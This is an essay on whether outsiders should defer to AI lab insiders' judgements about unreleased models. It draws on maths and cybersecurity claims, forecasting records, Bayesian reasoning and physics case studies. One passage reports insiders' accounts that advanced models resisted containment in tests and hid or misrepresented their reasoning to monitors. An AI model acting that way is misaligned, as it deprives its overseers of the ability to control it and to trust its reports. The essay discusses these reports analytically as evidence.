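Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who deserves credit for it. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the Yang–Mills construction. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes a sharper dispute in September, when an OpenAI model produced a proof, certified in Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his progress with Alpöge on a related problem and had adopted their method. Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI.

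A model can seem more original than it is when it doesn't cite its sources. In a second round of First Proof, several models solved one problem by adapting the way people had solved a similar one. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, was surprised by an "egregious" lack of citations in the models' answers, according to Nature. Lab staff who don't know the field could easily mistake a borrowed idea for a new one, while a specialist is much more likely to recognise it.

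Importance is even harder to check. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the unit distance result had improved mathematicians' understanding of the problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample. In its announcement, OpenAI also predicted that AI was about to take a "very serious role" in creative research, above all in AI research. The nine mathematicians had verified the theorem but not this prediction, and a reader could easily trust both on their authority.

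### Security flaws

Some security claims are almost as easy to check as proofs. If a lab says its model found a flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can try to reproduce it. But the lab can't responsibly publish the flaw until the maintainers have fixed it, so most outsiders have to wait to check the claim.

*How scary is Claude Mythos?* (Wiblin, 2026), a podcast episode recorded two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, shows how much outsiders had to take on trust. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including one that had survived 27 years in an operating system known for its security. It also reported that Mythos Preview could turn flaws in Firefox into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.6. But it gave details of only about 1% of the flaws the model had found, because maintainers had not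 yet fixed the rest.

Suppose 1% came to 30 flaws, and outsiders confirmed them all. If Anthropic had picked them at random, outsiders could be about 95% sure that at least 90% of all the reported flaws were genuine. But maintainers had already fixed these 30, and they are unlikely to fix a flaw they don't think is real. So the 30 would probably all be genuine even if many of the others were not.

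Outsiders can also repeat a claim in stronger terms. Wiblin, who works for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told listeners that Anthropic had built an AI that could break into "almost any computer on Earth". He relied on Anthropic's documents, so the podcast added no new evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly said that his company was seeing similar results with its own model. His remark was more independent, although OpenAI also gains if people think AI models are powerful.

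Government testers could run Mythos Preview themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities more than they support any suggestion that it was far ahead of its rivals, since GPT-5.5 came close to it in those tests.

Sceptics have tried to reproduce some of the model's discoveries of software flaws with other models. These replications are less informative when the other model is shown only the few lines of code that contain the flaw, because finding it among millions of lines is much harder. If a small public model succeeds with those few lines, the flaw was not hard to recognise, but it may still have been hard to find. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program and count their false alarms as well as the flaws they find.

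Outsiders responded much more quickly to the attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Mythos Preview had found the attack while working with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, the trade site PostQuantum.com reported.

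The HAWK designers' withdrawal is unusually strong evidence that the attack is correct. They understood HAWK as well as anyone and had a strong reason to look for a mistake in the attack. If it had been wrong, they would very probably have said so. Praise from Anthropic's own staff would have been much weaker evidence, because they might have been impressed whether or not the attack was correct.

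### Expectations of GPT-5

Outside checks rarely settle claims about a model's general ability as clearly as they did in the HAWK case. In July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman said in a podcast interview that the model had answered a question he couldn't, and that he had felt useless beside it. At the launch on 7 August, he compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert.

GPT-5 disappointed many users. Some asked for an older model, GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. METR's test results were more favourable. It found that GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take people two hours and 17 minutes, roughly in line with the trend in earlier models.

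These findings are compatible. A model can answer one hard question very well, improve at the usual rate and still disappoint people who expected a leap. Altman's story was evidence about one question. To test "PhD-level" properly, someone would have had to say which tasks the term covered and how often the model should succeed at them.

Users may also have underestimated GPT-5. Altman said that on the first day a fault in the system that chose between versions of the model had made GPT-5 seem much less capable, so thousands of complaints from that day may have had one cause. Outsiders' opinions can be as correlated as those of staff made too hopeful by a good demonstration, and a bad launch can make the public too pessimistic.

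### Why the record gives no error rate

The share of correct claims in the table doesn't measure the accuracy of insiders' beliefs, because companies choose what to announce. Suppose a lab's staff are 80% confident in each of 100 claims about an unreleased model. The company publishes the 20 with the best evidence, and 19 of them hold up. Of the 80 it keeps private, 40 are true. The public would see that 95% of the published claims were correct, and might think the staff underconfident. But only 59 of the 100 claims are true, so the staff are overconfident by 21 percentage points.

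Checks made before an announcement also hide failures. Outside mathematicians examined both the unit distance proof and the zeta result before the companies published them. If they had found a fatal error, the companies would probably have announced nothing, and there would be no failure to count. Asking outsiders first is good practice, but the announced successes then can't show how often the staff had been wrong before the checks.

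The October release gives some idea of how many failures a lab can leave unpublished. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and arranged the results in 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems. Staff who followed the whole effort saw many more failures than readers of the papers did, and may have had a more sober view of the model than colleagues who were shown only the successes.

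Selection can also make labs look worse than they are, because an embarrassing mistake such as Weil's gets more news coverage than an accurate but dull claim. The table has the same bias, because it contains only claims that became well known.

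## Whether insiders simply know better

Companies choose which claims to publish, so the record of checked claims can't tell an outsider how far to trust a lab's staff in general. A defender of the staff could reply that outsiders should trust them anyway, because they know more:

1. Insiders have all the evidence that the public has, and more.
2. People with more evidence judge better.
3. Outsiders who disagree with insiders should therefore move towards them.

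Sometimes insiders plainly do know better. In the days before Levent Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, anyone who disagreed with him about it should have deferred to him.

Some of what insiders know is also hard to put into words. A 2023 essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argues that OpenAI's researchers, who had lived through years of failed attempts before GPT-4, gained an insight their critics could never share. The essay adds that this left them unable to hear criticism. An engineer who has trained many models may well sense when a new one is unusual. But past successes also make people confident of the next one, whether or not the evidence supports it.

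### What insiders do and don't see

Buck guesses that working at a leading AI company would teach him about as much as learning now everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer. Buck already hears a lot of industry gossip, so the gap between insiders and an ordinary reader is wider. He also expects the gap to grow if AI progress speeds up, because more would happen in 2.5 months and companies may become more secretive.

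Buck thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about safety, such as how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong in that training. Among the employees he knows who have this knowledge, some have moderately changed their views about the risk of misaligned AI because of it, while others say it made little difference.

Before release, insiders also can't see how millions of strangers will use a model, or how it will fail at tasks no employee thought to try. They can misjudge rivals too. According to Buck, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. He has also heard that OpenAI's staff wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to train models to reason step by step with reinforcement learning (rewarding them for good results). Inside knowledge is therefore most useful for judging what a model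 can do in the company's own tests, and less useful for predicting how the public will react or how far ahead the company is.

### What OpenAI's staff expected of ChatGPT

OpenAI's staff badly underestimated how popular ChatGPT would be. Before its launch on 30 November 2022, some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

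The day before ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", Business Insider reported. He later told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's staff knew ChatGPT far better than the public did, but they couldn't tell from that how the public would react to it. Their experience may even have misled them. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 three months before ChatGPT's release, and ChatGPT's weaker model may have seemed ordinary to anyone who had used GPT-4.

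The bets don't show whether the staff were overconfident, because the staff recorded their best guesses but not how sure they were. But every guess was too low by a factor of at least ten. If the errors had been independent, some guesses would probably have been too high, so the employees very likely shared a mistaken assumption. Insiders who influence one another can settle on an estimate that is too low or too high.

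### More information, more confidence

More evidence doesn't always improve judgement much. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students, the life story of a real young man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and rated how likely they were to be right. Between the first instalment and the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, when guessing would have scored 20%, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Their overconfidence grew from about 7 points to 25.

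Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report three further studies in which extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. They suggest that people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use well. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) describes a betting experiment in which sports fans earned less when they knew the teams' names, yet kept believing that the names helped them.

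The pattern isn't universal. In a 1986 experiment on estimating quantities, people with more information made more accurate predictions and were less overconfident.

Oskamp's participants could only read what he gave them, and they didn't learn whether their answers were right. AI researchers can choose what to test, and the results can show that they were wrong. An engineer who has watched a model attempt 200 bug fixes should know much better how well it fixes bugs than one who has watched it attempt five. But when an engineer predicts whether the model will transform the economy, another month of using it may be more like reading another chapter of the young man's life, which adds detail and makes the engineer feel better informed without testing the prediction.

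Oskamp's result is a reason to discount insiders' certainty, but not to ignore their opinions. His participants were no less accurate at the end than at the start. If an insider with months of experience is 90% sure of a broad claim, an outsider can reasonably take this as evidence for the claim and still suspect that 90% is too high.

### Sceptics who were wrong

Outsiders have often underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability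 of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

The specialists' better forecasts give some reason to defer to people who know the field. If the four results were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid progress in AI, so they are closer to a single result, and any one of them favours the specialists by only about 2 to 1 or, at most, about 4 to 1.

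Some outsiders were also slow to learn from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a test that ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

Forecasts about mathematics were further off. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) were more optimistic, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.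 Claude helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026. The experts' forecast probably implied a low chance of success so soon, though the early proof doesn't refute it.

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what leaders promised in six would have forecast well. The judgement is informal because leaders seldom state their predictions precisely enough to score.

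Other forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends with superintelligence, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and the former OpenAI employee Kokotajlo (2026), found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

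Someone who was right about benchmarks may still be wrong about danger. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. So the sceptics' failures on benchmarks are a good reason to take insiders seriously about the next benchmark, but a weaker reason to accept their views on risk.

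### How far an outsider should move

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a lab's new model is a breakthrough. The lab's staff are enthusiastic, which the outsider would expect 90% of the time if the model were a breakthrough and 30% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. If staff would be enthusiastic about an ordinary model only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 18, and the outsider should move from 10% to 67%.

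How often staff are enthusiastic when the claim is false is their false-alarm rate. Two outsiders can agree that insiders know more and still disagree widely about the model, because they assume different false-alarm rates:

| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's new credence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 67% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |

An outsider who thinks 5% and 30% equally likely should average the two rates to 17.5% before doing the calculation, which gives a credence of 36%. Averaging the two final credences instead would give 46%, which is too high because it ignores that the staff's enthusiasm is itself evidence that they are excitable.

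How often staff recognise a real breakthrough matters less than how often they raise a false alarm. They can miss a breakthrough, as OpenAI's staff did when they failed to foresee ChatGPT's popularity, but recognising 45% of breakthroughs instead of 90% would only halve the likelihood ratio. The false-alarm rate could plausibly be 5% or 60%, a difference that changes the ratio twelvefold.

Correlation neglect, wishful thinking and flattering chatbots could all raise the false-alarm rate, but nobody has measured it inside an AI lab. An outsider can estimate it roughly from how the same people reacted to earlier models. If they called each of their last five models a breakthrough and only two deserved it, they raised false alarms about all three that didn't. Their enthusiasm for the sixth would then be very little evidence of a breakthrough, however much they know about the model.

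### Why secrecy keeps disagreements alive

In principle, insiders could persuade outsiders without revealing any secrets. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proved that if two people start with the same credences, revise them by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of each other's later credences in a claim, those later credences must be equal. This holds even if the two have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

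The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows, so a rational listener can learn from it without seeing the evidence.

Aumann gives an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. An insider tosses it once, gets heads, and thinks the next toss has a 2/3 chance of being heads. An outsider tosses it once, gets tails, and puts the chance at 1/3. If they share these estimates and each knows the other had one toss, they can work out each other's results, and both settle on 1/2.

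The exchange is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other has had. An insider who says 2/3 may have seen one head, three heads and one tail, or seven heads and three tails. The outsider should end up at 50% in the first case, 57% in the second and 62% in the third. Lab staff often put outsiders in this position. An employee may be free to say they are worried about a model, but not whether the worry comes from one alarming transcript or from hundreds of tests.

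Aumann's theorem implies that an insider and an outsider would reach agreement if they kept telling each other their revised credences. An insider who barely revises theirs after hearing the outsider's probably has a lot of evidence, and the outsider can take that into account in the next round. In practice, insiders usually speak to the public once, often anonymously, and say that they are excited or frightened without giving a probability.

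The other conditions fail too. People who join AI labs probably already had different expectations of AI from those of outsiders. Each side may also doubt the other's reasoning. Aumann notes that people who respect each other's abilities can still suspect each other of systematic bias, and he cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information. An outsider who suspects this of employees with valuable shares will not treat their credences as a fair summary of what they have seen. If the lab is an echo chamber, insiders have also learned to distrust outsiders.

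### The alarm of November 2026

The insiders who spoke to Mills agreed that their companies' unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, but disagreed about whether anyone can make them safe. Outsiders can defer to insiders about how powerful the models are, but to defer about safety they would first have to decide which insiders to believe.

An outsider can't decide whom to believe solely by who knows more. By Buck's account, a chief executive knows more than a technical employee, so on that basis the outsider would side with the executives. But several employees think those executives have lost touch with the risks, and the executives also have a lot of money at stake.

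Some of what the sources told Mills is close to direct observation. They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or gave a false account of it. People seldom invent test results, so an outsider should give these reports considerable weight, though staff may have misread what they saw. The view that a model is too dangerous ever to release is a prediction, and also depends on safeguards that nobody has built yet.

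The number of sources is weaker evidence than it seems. The two companies have thousands of employees, and a reporter could probably find two dozen worried ones even if the models were safe to release. Suppose the chance of finding that many was 90% if the models were too dangerous to release and 60% if they were not. An outsider who had put the chance that the models were too dangerous at 10% should then raise it only to 14%. A private survey in which most of the staff who had tested the models said they were worried would justify a much larger increase.

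In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) suggests that insiders and outsiders disagree partly because they are describing different things. Insiders "live in the future" because they run models with far more computing power than ordinary customers. One research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that models read and write) in about 36 hours, worth about $1,250 at current top prices. In the same time, a customer on a $200-a-month plan could use about 3 million.

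Figures from OpenAI support this. In mid-August, its median researcher by use of AI agents used more than $600 worth of AI a day. Parekh cites an estimate that the $200 plan provides about $2,500 worth of AI a month, which that researcher would use up in about four days.

The difference in computing power can't fully explain why insiders are more impressed, because a business can buy 31 million tokens of a public model for the same $1,250. If computing power is the main reason, outsiders who spend that much on a public model should be impressed too. If they aren't, the unreleased model itself is probably a bigger reason.

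Parekh expects ordinary consumers and businesses to see much less of these abilities over the next two to three years. His explanation is less reassuring about danger, because a criminal group could easily afford $1,250 on the day a company released the model.

Parekh also makes what he calls a devil's advocate case for the alarm. He argues that if governments won't slow the industry down, the worries of its own staff may be the next best way to do it. An employee who agrees has a reason to speak up when 20% confident in a worry instead of waiting for 80%. That raises the false-alarm rate, so outsiders should infer less from each warning.

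## How outside judgement can be brought in before release

A lab doesn't have to release a model to find out whether its staff are overrating it. It can give selected outsiders access, or test its staff's judgement with methods that physicists and forecasters already use. Outside feedback is most likely to correct what the staff believe if it meets five conditions:

- The outsiders have evidence of their own. Someone who reads only the company's summary will repeat its mistakes.
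- They can use the model itself, for long enough to find its weaknesses.
- They can publish what they find, whether or not the company likes it.
- They gain nothing from one answer rather than another.
- The staff have to respond. The pairs in Minson and Mueller's experiments saw outside estimates and still gave them too little weight.

Large physics experiments face a similar problem, because a team may work on private data for months before anyone else sees it.

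### BICEP2 and the dust

On 17 March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced the first direct evidence of inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion at the start of the universe. It had found a swirling pattern in the oldest light in the sky, which gravitational waves from inflation would produce. Dust in the Milky Way can produce the same pattern. Observing at several frequencies helps tell the two apart, because dust shines more strongly at higher frequencies, but BICEP2 observed at only one. The rival team behind the Planck satellite had measurements at several frequencies but would not share them.

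Brian Keating, a founding member of the BICEP2 team, writes in the magazine Nautilus that the team got round this by using a slide from a Planck scientist's talk, which they had found online. A team member turned its picture of the dust into numbers. Keating objected by email that the slide wasn't meant for that purpose, and the leaders replied that they could use it if they stated their assumptions. The team also feared that Planck would publish first. In the end all 49 members, including Keating, were convinced.

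Outsiders found the weak point in about two months. In *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region*, Flauger, Hill and Spergel (2014) argued that the team had underestimated how strongly the dust polarises light, which it had assumed to be about 5%. The predicted dust signal depends on the square of this figure, so doubling it to 10% would make the signal four times as large. The team had used six models of the dust, but all six depended, directly or indirectly, on the same doubtful figure, so their agreement meant little. Flauger and colleagues also found that dust alone fitted BICEP2's main measurements about as well as gravitational waves did, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

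Flauger and colleagues could show only that the signal might be dust, and it took data from the Planck satellite to settle the question. According to ESA's *Planck* (2015), the satellite's maps showed in September 2014 that dust was significant over the whole sky. The BICEP2/Keck and Planck teams then combined their data. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) reported strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for the gravitational waves.

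The BICEP2 team had checked its instrument carefully, splitting its data dozens of ways to look for inconsistencies. But the dust was in the sky, so it affected every part of the data equally, and no comparison between the parts could reveal it. Similarly, an AI lab can't discover that the answers to an internal benchmark were in the model's training data by rerunning the benchmark, however many times it does so.

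The critics also had a stake, since people at Princeton, where Spergel worked, were building rival experiments. That mattered less because the critics published their calculations, so anyone could check them.

### OPERA and the cable

OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, timed neutrinos that CERN sent 730 kilometres through the Earth. In September 2011 its team announced that the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would. The team said it had found no error after months of checks, but it did not claim to have overturned physics, and it asked other physicists to examine the result.

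Some members thought even this was premature. Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) reports that the decision to publish went to a vote and about ten senior members kept their names off the paper. One of them, Caren Hagner, warned, "There are so many things that people outside can't check."

In November the team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same answer. This ruled out one possible error, but the new test used the same timing system as the old one. ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, had a separate timing system. In March 2012 it found that its neutrinos had not exceeded the speed of light, according to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*. ICARUS had timed only seven neutrinos, but they were better evidence than the more than 15,000 behind OPERA's original result, because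 a fault in OPERA's timing had shifted all of its measurements together.

Hagner was right that only insiders could find the fault itself. *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012) reports that OPERA's own measurements in December 2011 revealed a bad connection in an optical fibre, which made the neutrinos seem 73 billionths of a second early. A clock that ran slightly fast partly offset this error. Two of the experiment's leaders resigned after a majority of its board voted no confidence in them, though not the two-thirds needed to force them out.

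OPERA's approach suits a lab that has a startling result it can't explain. The lab can publish the measurement, say it may be wrong, and ask others to repeat it. But outsiders who can't inspect the lab's test software may only be able to tell that something is wrong, so the staff still have to look for the fault.

### LIGO and the sealed envelope

To guard against their own excitement, the scientists at LIGO, two American observatories built to detect gravitational waves, and their partners at Virgo, a detector in Italy, agreed that a few members could secretly add fake signals to the data. A sealed envelope would show how many they had added, if any.

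A strong signal appeared on 16 September 2010. According to LIGO, the analysts calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper, an independent committee checked it, and everyone voted that the evidence was good enough to announce a discovery. On 14 March 2011, in front of about 300 colleagues, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was a fake.

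The team voted correctly, because they had found a fake that closely imitated two objects spiralling into each other. The exercise also improved how people worked in the meantime. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, says that the possibility of a fake gave every scientist a reason to doubt, whatever they had believed before. It also made the team agree on a standard of proof before a real discovery was at stake. But it was hard on them. One member recalls in Nautilus that they had never worked harder, and did not know whether it was all a joke.

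The exercise tested whether the team could recognise a real signal. To test whether it would also reject a false one, the organisers would have had to plant convincing noise. Weinstein describes a real case from a 2003 search with strict rules fixed in advance, where the only candidate turned out to be noise from a low-flying propeller plane. The rules didn't exclude planes, because private pilots were not allowed to fly there. The team argued for a long time about whether to drop the event.

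An AI lab could measure its staff's false-alarm rate by giving some of them the old model under the new one's name for the first few days, after warning everyone that some people would get the old one. Suppose that 16 of the 20 people with the new model call it a clear advance, and so do 10 of the 20 with the old one. The false-alarm rate is then 50%, and one person's enthusiasm has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. Outsiders need the false-alarm rate more than any other number, and no lab has published it. Some staff would recognise the old model, and the lab couldn't keep up the pretence for long, but a few days might cover the period when first impressions form.

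### Four steps for a new model

A lab could make the following routine without showing the model to anyone outside:

1. Before staff see any results or discuss the model, each privately writes down a credence in a list of claims that later tests will settle.
2. Reviewers compare the new model's outputs with the old one's without knowing which is which.
3. A critic with full access argues against the team's main conclusions, and the team answers in writing.
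4. Staff record their credences again, and someone outside the team scores both sets once the tests are done.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

B = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Here N is the number of claims, f is the credence as a number from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

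Suppose Priya and Tom each forecast five claims, of which three come true. Priya says 90% every time. Her penalty is 0.01 for each true claim and 0.81 for each false one, so her score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5, or 0.33. Tom says 60% every time and scores (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 5, or 0.24. Priya would have scored 0.25, which is better, if she had said 50% every time.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they say so, and 0.25 if they say 90% to impress their colleagues. Five claims are too few to judge anyone by, but if a whole team's scores on a long list get worse between the first forecast and the second, something that happened in between made its judgement worse.

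### Blind comparisons and critics

In a blind comparison, reviewers see two answers to the same request, in random order and without labels. If they prefer the new model's answer in 28 of 40 cases, the new model is probably better, because reviewers choosing at random would favour it at least that often in fewer than one in a hundred such tests.

A lab can also measure how much knowing a model's name affects reviewers' judgement. Suppose reviewers prefer the new model 85% of the time when they know which model is which, and 60% of the time when they don't. The new model is still better, but knowing the name adds 25 percentage points to how often reviewers prefer it. Robert Wood used the same principle when he secretly removed the prism from the N-ray apparatus. Blind comparison works best for short answers, because reviewers can't easily compare two month-long research projects side by side.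 Reviewers may also recognise a model by its style.

Before it released GPT-4, OpenAI had human reviewers compare its answers with GPT-3.5's without knowing which model had written which. According to OpenAI's technical report, they preferred GPT-4's answers on 70.2% of 5,214 requests. Developers have also put unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. OpenAI tested GPT-4o there under a code name in spring 2024. These votes provide outside feedback, but they measure what people like in a short conversation, not whether the model can do research.

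The evidence on assigned critics is mixed. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though their members were less satisfied. But in 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who sincerely disagreed prompted more and better ideas than one playing devil's advocate. A lab should therefore choose someone who already has doubts. Anthropic has something close to this role, an internal team that stress-tests the company's safety arguments. In October 2025 it published the team's review of one of its risk reports. But the reviewers are still employees, with the same colleagues as everyone else and, like them, shares in the company.

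Forecasts are the least developed of these methods. Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI recorded a prediction of the model's score on a coding test, but it calculated the prediction from smaller models rather than asking staff for theirs. No lab appears to have published its staff's forecasts with a measure of how accurate they were.

### What an early tester of GPT-4 saw

Labenz recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he got access to GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, because his company was an OpenAI customer. Within hours he thought it would transform the economy. The OpenAI staff he spoke to weren't sure it would be useful for office work.

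In this case the outsider, Labenz, was more excited about the model than the staff were. He later guessed that most of them were not yet using AI much in their own work, because earlier models had not been good enough to help. Outside feedback can therefore correct insiders who underrate their model as well as those who overrate it.

Labenz then joined the red team, a group OpenAI had asked to look for dangerous behaviour. He says it had about 30 members, only half of them active, and that he worked 80 hours a week for two months. He supported the launch but told OpenAI that it did not have the model under control. When the company would not tell him its safety plans, he approached a member of its board. The board member had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was strong, but had not used it. OpenAI removed Labenz from the red team for talking to people outside the company, and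 told the board member that he could not be trusted.

This account comes only from Labenz, concerns one board member, and doesn't include OpenAI's side. Labenz also had a limited view. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he found its safeguards far more effective than those he had tested, and he came to trust the company more. He had also exaggerated when he called GPT-4 a superintelligence for more than 80% of people. But a board that relies on demonstrations sees only what the staff choose to show, and an afternoon with the model would have given its members some evidence of their own.

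Labenz had plenty of access and ran his own tests, but he was not free to publish, and nobody at OpenAI had to respond to his report.

### Testing before release today

Government institutes and independent evaluators now test many leading models before release, but the companies largely decide how much time and access the testers get. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR could read the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR had more time for its 2026 assessment inside Anthropic, but its access was still restricted.

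In a few weeks, outside testers can check whether a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, but not whether it will transform science. On the second question, they may have little more evidence than the staff do. They can still report that the evidence is inconclusive, which is useful if the staff think otherwise.

Several proposals would make outside testing more regular. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed laws that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside the labs. He also suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

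The evaluators inside labs are this plan's most promising check on what staff believe. They could see the failures as well as the successes, and could record their own forecasts while staff were still forming theirs. The wait would also help, because it would give people time to collect evidence before the staff's opinion of one model shaped the next. But someone who can see only a company's safety practices, and not its models, can judge how carefully the staff reached a conclusion but not whether it is true.

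Who chooses and pays the evaluators also matters. Anthropic's earlier plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that an independent evaluator publish a review of each leading developer's tests and risk reports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* adds that evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system for assigning them would stop companies from picking the most lenient. Without such a system, an evaluator who hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to agree with its staff.

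Deadlines can also weaken outside evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which a US government centre would have to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished in time. Evaluators can correct a lab's beliefs without the power to block a release, but they need time to finish their work.

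Illinois will require large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. A yearly audit will come too late to correct the staff's first impressions of most models. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using it. Auditors could still compare what staff had predicted about earlier models with what happened, if the company had kept a record. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores, who criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

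### What outside judgement costs

Every extra tester can leak information about the model. A company that fears leaks will choose testers it trusts, who are more likely to share its views. It may also drop testers who talk to anyone outside, as OpenAI dropped Labenz. Outside access also creates more ways for someone to steal or misuse a dangerous model, which matters most for models such as Mythos Preview that can find unknown security flaws.

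A lab can avoid much of this risk by showing outsiders a random sample of the model's outputs instead of giving them access to the model. They could compare the outputs with an older model's without knowing which is which, or judge how impressive a research result is. The lab would have to let someone else draw the sample, or outsiders would see only the model's best work. Outputs that reveal security flaws are themselves dangerous to share, so for those a few vetted testers are probably the best option.

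Testing also takes time, and a team that fears a rival will publish or release first will be tempted to skip it. BICEP2's team went ahead without Planck's data partly because it expected Planck to publish first. A rule that applied to every lab would reduce this pressure, since no lab would fall behind the others by waiting.

Evaluators who work inside a lab for months may also come to think like the staff. They hear the same conversations, make friends and may hope for a job there. In the earlier model of the feedback loop between colleagues, a steady outside view lowered the team's credence from 99% to 92%. If the outsider gradually adopts the team's view, the credence returns to 99%, and the team may feel safer than before because an independent evaluator agrees with it.

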